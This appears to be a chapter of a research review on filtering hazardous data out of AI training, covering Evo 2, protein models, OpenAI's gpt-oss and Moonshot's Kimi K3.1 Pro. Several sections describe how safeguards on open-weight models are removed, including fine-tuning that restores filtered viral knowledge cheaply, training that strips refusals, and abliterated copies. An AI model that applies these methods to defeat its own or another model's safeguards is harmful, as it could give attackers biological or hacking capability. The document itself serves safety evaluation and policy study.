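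### Retraining Evo 2 on a virus's relatives

In October 2025, Wei, Che and colleagues at Scale AI, Princeton University and other institutions published *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, which tests how much protection excluding viral sequences from training gives. The paper introduces BioRiskEval, which has three kinds of test, and applies it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2.

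One kind measures how well a model predicts the genomes of viruses found in people. The score is perplexity, which for a sequence of $N$ nucleotides is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A model that always predicted the next letter with certainty would score 1, and one that gave all four letters equal odds would score 4. Another kind of test measures how closely the model's ranking of mutations matches the ranking from laboratory experiments, using about 156,000 mutations from 16 sets of experiments. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The remaining test measures how well the model's activations predict virulence, using 369 records of how lethal strains of one virus were in mice.

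Wei and colleagues tested whether an attacker would need sequences from the exact target virus. They held back one species from a genus, a group of closely related species, and fine-tuned Evo 2 on the others. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. The fine-tuning took 0.72 hours on a single H100, a high-end Nvidia graphics card. They found the same result with a second genus.

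Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this is not surprising, since closely related viruses have similar genomes. The result still means that a developer gains little by removing one dangerous species if its relatives are easy to find. Transfer between more distant relatives was much weaker. When the researchers held back an entire genus and trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20 percent in one family, but perplexity remained above the level for harmless DNA. In the other family, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement.

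Fine-tuning on a wide range of viruses also improved Evo 2's ranking of mutations. After 2,000 steps, or 28.9 hours on an H100, its average correlation with the experiments rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM-2, which was trained without filtering out viruses, but this is a low bar because ESM-2 is relatively poor at this task for viral proteins. In a plain-language account, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable malicious use.

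In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, a separate group (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) got a weaker recovery when they fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes from a broad mix of human viruses. They fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria, to check whether any improvement came from the human viruses in particular. On 12 human viruses that neither copy had seen, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the bacterial-virus copy and 3.55 for the human-virus copy. The difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant, and all three scores are close to the 4 that blind guessing would give.

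The copy trained on human viruses was slightly better than chance at predicting which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a program built for the task scored 0.8. For that one task, the filter withheld an ability that a better tool already provided, though a general model might help with many tasks that have no specialised tool. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have reduced its performance.

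The two studies differ most in their training data. Wei and colleagues' fastest recovery used thousands of sequences from the held-back virus's closest relatives, whereas Black and colleagues used 110 genomes from many kinds of virus. What an attacker can recover seems to depend heavily on having data from viruses closely related to the target.

### Reading signals from the filtered model

Wei and colleagues also found a way to get predictions about viruses from Evo 2 without changing its weights. They used a linear probe, the same kind of simple program that Li and colleagues had used to look for knowledge left behind by RMU. If $h$ is the list of activations that a sequence produces at one layer, the probe predicts a laboratory measurement $y$ by multiplying each activation by a number and adding up the results:

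$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ to 5,600 mutations with known effects, then tested the probe on 148,505 others. Its predictions correlated with the measurements at about 0.16, comparable to ESM-2's score. Another probe, fitted to 37 virulence records, predicted the remaining 332 with a correlation of up to 0.46, depending on the layer. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses beforehand hardly improved either result. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining despite the filter.

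That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The mutation probe was trained on thousands of laboratory results, many on the same proteins used in the test, while ESM-2 made its predictions without any. The comparison therefore shows that a filtered model with laboratory data can match an unfiltered model without it, but not that the two models contain equal knowledge of viruses.

As a check, Wei and colleagues fitted the same probes to Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model that had not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 53 percent higher for mutations and 77 percent higher for virulence, which puts Llama's at roughly 0.10 and 0.26. Llama therefore reached more than half of Evo 2's correlation on both measures, presumably because a probe can pick up simple regularities in the DNA letters.

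Evo 2's remaining advantage may come from general rules it learned from the rest of life, such as which kinds of change tend to break a protein, which also apply to viruses. If so, filtering out viral data could not remove the signal unless the developer also removed much of ordinary genetics. This is a modest but concrete case of the objection that a model could work out a missing subject from neighbouring ones. An attacker would still need laboratory measurements to fit the probe, and the resulting predictions would be weak.

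### Protein models with and without viruses

Neither group could compare the retrained Evo 2 with an Evo 2 trained on viral sequences from the start, because no such model exists. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reported this kind of comparison for protein models. The team, led by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained versions of ESM-2 from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens.

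Their broadest filter removed every viral protein and any non-viral proteins similar enough to reveal information about them, a total of 4.8 percent of the database entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11 percent. The researchers tested the models on filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations and predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

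Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The damage grew with model size. The three smallest models showed no clear loss in ranking mutations, but filtering lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Filtering also worsened predictions of how viral proteins fold in models with 150 million parameters or more, though by less than 3 percentage points even in the largest model.

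This happened because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196, while that of the model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071. The filtered model therefore got

$$\frac{0.071}{0.196} \approx 36\%$$

of the benefit of being larger, compared with 99 percent for other proteins. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 13 to 60 percent. Still, it explains why a filter can look useless on a small model and effective on a large one. A small model learns little about viruses even when it trains on them, so a filter has little to take away.

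The loss of ability was uneven across viral families, which the averages don't show. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, one accounted for about 77 percent of the 3-billion-parameter model's loss at filling in amino acids. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model had got worse at ranking mutations. The model's ranking ability was almost unchanged for two other families, which had nine and five sets of experiments. The unfiltered model had performed best on the family with the largest loss. A developer who reports only an average could therefore imply that filtering protects against all viruses when most of the protection applies to one family.

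### Recovery for less than 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the cost of the computing needed in dollars, based on their estimates and their assumption that an H100 costs $4 an hour.

| Parameters | Filling in viral proteins | Ranking viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
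| 8 and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $24 |

The largest model needed at most 1.4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, less than half a percent of what it had processed in pretraining. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but an attacker would hardly notice. The recovered model seems to be a full substitute for the unfiltered one. After both were trained further on laboratory measurements, the two models' correlations for viral mutations were within 0.001 of each other.

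Larger models take more compute to restore, partly because they have more weights to update for each token. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to offset this by needing fewer tokens. The larger models did improve faster with each step, but filtering had reduced their performance more, so they needed more tokens overall to recover.

Recovery is still inexpensive, because filtering doesn't damage the model's ability to learn. The filtered model has learned the general patterns of proteins and lacks only the viral sequences. Anyone who supplies them can finish training that the developer has mostly paid for. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but their own figures give this limited support. Going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters multiplied the cost by between three and six. If that trend continued, restoring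 a model of 100 billion parameters would cost a few thousand dollars, although this estimate extrapolates from only two model sizes.

Laboratories often fine-tune protein models on their own measurements, so Maiwald and colleagues tried this with non-viral proteins only. The filtered model's correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral experiments, the same training closed 33 percent. The unfiltered model improved too, so the filtered one still ended 0.091 behind it. The gains probably came from both models getting better at predicting mutations in general. But if a developer promises that a filtered model will stay below a fixed level of ability on viruses, ordinary users could push it above that level by accident.

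The study may understate or overstate how well filtering works. The researchers trained each model only once and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have increased it further. The only attack they tried was straightforward fine-tuning, and an easier one may exist. Some newer protein models look up related sequences while they work, and a user could give such a model the missing viral sequences.

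### Controlling the sequences

More encouragingly, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, and training on the remaining viruses did little to fill the gap. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that in Evo 2, knowledge carried over easily between species but poorly between genera.

If a model needs sequences from a virus's family to learn about that virus, restricting access to those sequences could slow an attacker down. Most known viral sequences are already public and no one can withdraw them, so restrictions would make more sense for new data, such as future measurements of which mutations make a virus spread more easily. The restrictions could cover a narrow set of viruses and leave data on the rest available for research. They would also have to cover close relatives of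 those viruses, because Evo 2 quickly learned a held-back species from others in its genus.

A narrow filter would also interfere less with legitimate work. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but caused only 1.6 times as much average loss on viral proteins. This is probably because the virus family that dominated the results infects humans, so both filters removed much of it. A vaccine researcher might prefer a model with a narrow gap in its viral knowledge, though Black and colleagues note that any limit on such knowledge may hold back vaccine work.

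### How far this carries over to language models

The protein results match Rathi and Radford's language-model results, in which filtering also had a greater effect on larger models before any attack. Unlike Maiwald and colleagues, Rathi and Radford did not find that larger models needed a growing share of their pretraining tokens to recover through relearning. This difference may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models of every size on the same amount of data.

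Computing costs little in both cases. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the long fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' language model would cost about $50, though that run did not achieve full recovery. The training material differs more. A protein model lacks the viral sequences themselves, which public databases list under the names of the viruses. An attacker can collect them using the same labels that the developer used to remove them.

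Hazardous knowledge in text isn't catalogued the way viral sequences are. It is scattered across papers, lecture notes and forum posts, mixed with errors and irrelevant detail, and someone has to recognise which passages matter. O'Brien and colleagues found that a classifier's selection of removed documents restored less knowledge than an expert's reading list did. So the ease of restoring a protein model's knowledge doesn't show that a language model's would be as easy to restore.

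However, the clean labels are also a reason to take the protein results seriously, because they let Maiwald and colleagues' broadest filter remove viral proteins and their close relatives about as thoroughly as anyone could. The models still recovered for the price of a few textbooks. When a filtered language model relearns quickly, the cause may be documents that the classifier missed, but that explanation is less likely here. A more accurate text filter may remove more knowledge, but accuracy alone won't stop a model from learning the subject later.

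None of these studies tested whether knowledge spreads between related topics in a language model as it does between related viruses, and this is harder to predict. Text explains principles as well as facts, so a language model that relearned about one pathogen from review articles might also learn a good deal about others. A protein model is trained only on sequences and seems to need examples from each viral family.

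Biological models and language models also help different people. A ranked list of mutations is of little use to someone who can't interpret it or work with a virus, whereas a chatbot can explain each step to a beginner. Until recently, retraining a biological model took specialist skill too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that data filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it, and that language models can now help people remove the safeguards from open biological models. This is mostly programming, so a language model could help even if its developer had filtered all virology out of its training data.

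## OpenAI's gpt-oss, filtered and then deliberately fine-tuned for harm

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight language models whose licence lets anyone modify them. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, and runs on a single high-end graphics card. OpenAI had filtered weapons-related text out of the training data. Before the release, it also trained a private copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what an attacker might be able to do with the weights.

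### What OpenAI filtered

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI removed harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the dangers of the release, adds that the company cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Neither document explains how the filters recognize hazardous text or how much they removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that none of the developers who report filtering for safety, including OpenAI, describe their methods.

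The filter did no obvious damage to the model's general ability. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0 percent on MMLU and 80.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it nearly matched OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of health conversations. But OpenAI published no scores for an unfiltered gpt-oss, so outsiders can't tell how much the filter lowered the model's scores, or whether it removed enough to affect them at all.

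### The result that O'Brien called negative

After Chen and colleagues reported some success with filtering, O'Brien wrote that such positive results were hard to reconcile with "OpenAI's negative results". He didn't say which results he meant, but the description fits a short passage in Wallace and colleagues' paper.

That passage compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini in the same way, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better at biology. After they removed its refusals with the same training they had used on gpt-oss, the two models performed about equally well. Wallace and colleagues conclude that "pre-training filtering did not lead to easy wins", and they write in a chart caption that "bio downsampling did not have a substantial effect".

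The result is fairly called negative, but it is narrow. Halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject from it. A fact that appeared in 40 documents would still appear in about 20, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The comparison is also between two different models, not a matched pair like those that O'Brien's and Chen's teams trained. OpenAI doesn't say in the paper whether o4-mini's data had gone through the GPT-4o filters too. If it had, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of those filters. So OpenAI's result doesn't contradict the positive ones, though it does suggest that gpt-oss knows about as much biology as one would expect from a model of its general ability.

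Wallace and colleagues also find the result encouraging because it may mean that an attacker would gain little by giving gpt-oss more biology text. If so, that is mainly because the model had lost little to filtering. They list as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might have made the model more capable than their attack did. They didn't try this, so their worst-case test left out the most direct attack on a filtered model.

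### Malicious fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues tested what they call malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model for harm, as an attacker would, before anyone else can. Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger by counting how often the released version refused harmful requests, but that count is a poor guide to the danger of a model whose refusals anyone can remove.

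OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who has technical skill, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. The researchers then trained one copy to do biology with a web browser and another to solve hacking problems on a computer. OpenAI has not released either copy.

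The main threshold was the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level. In July 2025, less than a month before the gpt-oss release, it had begun treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

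The table compares the biology copy with o3 and three open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The expert scores are OpenAI's baselines from human specialists.

| Biology test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | lower | within noise of all three |
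| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (strong individual), 80% (consensus) | 1 point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | lower | slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | lower | significantly above all three |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | not given | about equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |

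The altered model did best on tests of knowledge and worst on finding mistakes in laboratory work. It beat the expert score on the long-answer questions, but no model reached the expert score on either test of lab procedures, even though the researchers had given gpt-oss extra training on that skill. In the model card, which covers the release version rather than the near-final version in the paper, o3 ranks first on the multiple-choice test as well. The card also reports that every model scored above the human average of 40 percent on separate virology troubleshooting questions. That result casts some doubt on a filter aimed at biosecurity knowledge, although models could search the web during this test, except for blocked sites that might give away the answers.

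The most relevant result for the proposal to replace refusals with missing knowledge is that the released gpt-oss scored zero on the long answers because it always refused. Without refusals, its answers beat the experts' baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. So the refusals had provided most of the protection, and the specialist training that only a well-funded attacker could afford added comparatively little to the model's performance.

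The researchers didn't fine-tune the other open models for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the tests underestimate what an attacker could do with those models. gpt-oss's lead was probably smaller than it looks. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little, but it also means that the other open models may have been more dangerous than their scores suggest.

### Hacking, where the training hardly helped

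Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers used capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They counted a contest as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. On professional-level contests, the altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to the model card, and its gain over the unaltered gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimate that reaching a 75 percent success rate would take 367 attempts per contest. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code in private, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

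They also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attack needs a series of connected steps. No model completed an attack on any of the networks without hints.

The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so removing refusals didn't help. The web browser didn't help much either. The altered model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from poor work habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Data filtering has little to do with these problems. They would also make a model worse at ordinary programming, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix them, and a more persistent model could be much better at hacking without any new training data about it.

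### The rule behind the release

OpenAI describes its release decisions as holistic, and the paper says only that its results contributed to this one. But the model card sets out two questions, whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to High and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Together they amount to a rough rule. If $c$ is the model's capability after malicious fine-tuning, $H$ is the High level and $b$ is the capability of the best open model already available, the developer can release the weights when

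$$c < H \quad \text{and} \quad c - b \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is some small margin. OpenAI gives no number for it, and no single score measures $c$.

The rule has a real strength, because it starts from the assumption that someone will remove the refusals and covers what happens next. But it doesn't require the model to lack hazardous knowledge. Under the margin condition, a model can have extensive knowledge of pathogens as long as other open models have nearly as much. Someone who changes its values or removes its refusals still gets a model with that knowledge, and the release is acceptable only because that person could already have downloaded a similar one.

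OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss depended partly on which models it was compared with. OpenAI first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally did better. During testing, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

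Small margins also add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some measure of danger, and ten developers in turn each release a model that is 4 points better than the last. Every release passes the margin condition, and open models end up at 80. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. The High condition would stop the climb if every developer applied it, but a developer that ignores it raises $b$ for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues also expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues. They think continued safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop people from training a model toward certain tasks.

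Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach relies on a target that keeps changing and on the company's internal framework, without external oversight. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI was thus more open about its testing than its competitors, but that testing could protect people only from OpenAI's own model.

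### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI did ask outsiders to examine its method, which partly answers the complaint about oversight. The reviewers were SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in lab procedures and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online.

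Their influence was limited. METR (2025) says it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

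METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer about what would count as High. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used, so the classification seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot mistakes in lab procedures. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can check that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 itself was safely below High.

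METR also mentions a case that OpenAI's assumptions left out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result. An attacker who built on that version would benefit from the company's money and expertise. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes that people can customize open models freely.

### Altered copies and newer rivals

Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of abliterated copies of gpt-oss, edited to remove refusals, within months of its release. OpenAI's testing is the closest published guide to the knowledge in these copies. In the model card, OpenAI reports that all the versions without refusals seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five stages of creating a biological threat. Abliteration adds no knowledge, so an abliterated copy should contain roughly what OpenAI's version did before its specialist training,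 apart from any damage done by the edit.

Such a copy would also get many things wrong. On a test of obscure facts without web access, the original gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8 percent of questions correctly and 78.2 percent incorrectly. OpenAI says it expects this of smaller models, and that looking things up tends to help. An abliterated copy with a search tool would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

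OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content according to a written policy, and published safety evaluations comparing it with the original model. Such evaluations usually test whether a model is willing to comply with harmful requests, and can miss a change in its knowledge.

The comparisons from August 2025 are now badly out of date. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3, and open models have also advanced. In the autumn of 2026, O'Brien pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that benchmarks place level with Anthropic's Fable. Another commenter disputed that ranking and expected the open-weight version Moonshot planned to release to be much weaker than the one it was demonstrating. If O'Brien is closer to the truth and the weights are released, a developer applying OpenAI's rule could use that model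 as the baseline and show that almost any new model exceeds it by only a small margin. The decision would then depend almost entirely on the High condition, whose criteria OpenAI has not published.

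## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Most of the filtering experiments so far concerned biology or medicine, and most used small models. On October 24, 2026, Beijing time, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a flagship model about 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot had tried filtering out hacking knowledge. According to The Indian Express, it removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning, and kept general coding. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

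Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face by November 4, as it had promised. The licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement only if it takes in more than $20 million a year. For most people, the model's size is a larger obstacle than the licence. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the 2.8 trillion parameters at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Nobody will run that on a home graphics card, but a company or a well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware.

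### What Kimi K3 could do

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of extra training, so K3 is the natural baseline. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking ability that month. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

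One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. It gets partial credit for earlier stages, such as crashing V8, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and diverting the program from its normal course. The final stage is running code of the model's own choosing. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 did not reach the final stage on any flaw, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

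The other test was to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got through 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 through 11 and the best American models through 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. They cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network and that its designers had planted a route through it.

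*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, was more favorable. It found that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes much more consistently than GLM-5.2. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. The best closed models started solving some of them in early 2026, and K3 had done the same by the summer.

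K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the government tests. For the American closed models, the testers had to switch the safeguards off first. So K3's hacking was limited by its ability, and there was little refusal to remove. By August 8 someone had abliterated K3, according to SHS-Lab's *Kimi K3 Abliterated*. That edit probably changed very little for hacking, though it might matter for other subjects.

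K3 may have been weak at hacking because its training data was, in effect, filtered by accident. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain the low exploit scores, because those outputs would have contained little hacking for K3 to copy. The allegation is unproven, and K3 may simply have been a weaker model.

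### Where the hacking skill came from

While developing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of how the company responded. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training follows the main pretraining run and uses a more selective mix of text. According to Maier, the model picked up the skill from a broad collection of coding material, and Moonshot had never set out to teach it to hack.

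The two sources teach a model in different ways. In mid-training, as in pretraining, the model learns to predict text that someone else wrote. If an article explains a trick for getting around a memory protection, the model may learn the trick, and if the developer removes every such article, it won't learn it there. Reinforcement learning uses environments. An environment consists of a task, a computer for the model to work on and an automatic check of whether it succeeded. If $\tau$ is everything the model does in one attempt and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the simplest form of this training moves the weights in the direction

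$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

This makes the actions in successful attempts more likely next time. The model generates the attempts itself, so it can learn a method that appears nowhere in its training text. A filter that only searched documents would miss this source, so Moonshot also had to remove tasks.

The removal came after pretraining, however. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so Moonshot did not repeat K3's original pretraining. Whatever K3 had learned about security from the web stayed in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models from scratch, so those models were never trained on the material that was filtered out.

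### From 90.5 to 81 percent

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removals. It used an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to get its own code running. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for K3 and DeepSeek's model, and IT之家's benchmark table adds one for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

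| Model | Exploit tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5 |

Without the removals, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. The removals prevented

$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 17\%$$

of that gain. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. The comparison looks somewhat better for Moonshot when expressed in failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent.

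Even the 9.5-point difference may be partly luck. All five scores match fractions of 21 after rounding (7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21), so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removals. Two coin flips come up the same way half the time, so a difference of two tasks is very weak evidence that the removals did anything. With 42 tasks the difference would be four, which is still not conclusive. Training each version several times would help settle the matter, but would be extremely expensive at this scale.

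The limit of three attempts also matters. Suppose that all the tasks were equally hard and that each attempt succeeded with probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. The released model's score would then give

$$1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.81 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.42$$

and with five attempts it would solve about 94 percent, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks differ, and some may be beyond the model however often it tries, so this overstates the benefit of persistence. But an attacker working on a private copy of the target software can afford many more than three attempts.

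Moonshot produced all of these numbers itself, and nobody had verified them when it announced the model. Outsiders can use the released weights to test the filtered version on public benchmarks, but they can't repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version and Moonshot's private test.

Moonshot's published benchmark table doesn't include the unfiltered version either, so it doesn't show how much general programming ability the model lost through the removals. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical work at a computer's command line, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. On Program Bench, another coding test, it scored 31.5 percent to Opus 5.5's 65.0. Agent Arena, an independent ranking of how well models do real users' work, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall after more than 17,500 sessions, IT之家 reported. The model evidently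 still programs well, though users seem to find it further from the best closed models than some of Moonshot's benchmarks suggest.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology consists of experimental results that a model can't deduce, so filtering them out of the training data can leave a real gap in what it knows. In exploit development, the model can get most of the specific facts from the program it is attacking, since the flaw is in the source code and the model can inspect the layout of the compiled program. It needs to be able to read unfamiliar code, work out what happens in memory when something goes wrong, and write a small program that takes advantage of it. Ordinary programmers do the first two whenever they fix a difficult bug.

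A model can also find and fix its mistakes by running its code. If a first attempt crashes the target in the wrong place, the model can look at the crash, change a few lines and try again seconds later. A model that lacks a particular hacking technique can therefore sometimes rediscover it by trial and error. A model without virology knowledge can't rediscover experimental results this way, because a chatbot can't run the experiments, and a biologist who guesses wrong about a virus may lose weeks.

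The UK AI Security Institute saw something like this in a later test of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the target as a simulated company network with modern protections and no planted route through it. The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the services they found, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. These are good engineering habits that no list of forbidden documents covers.

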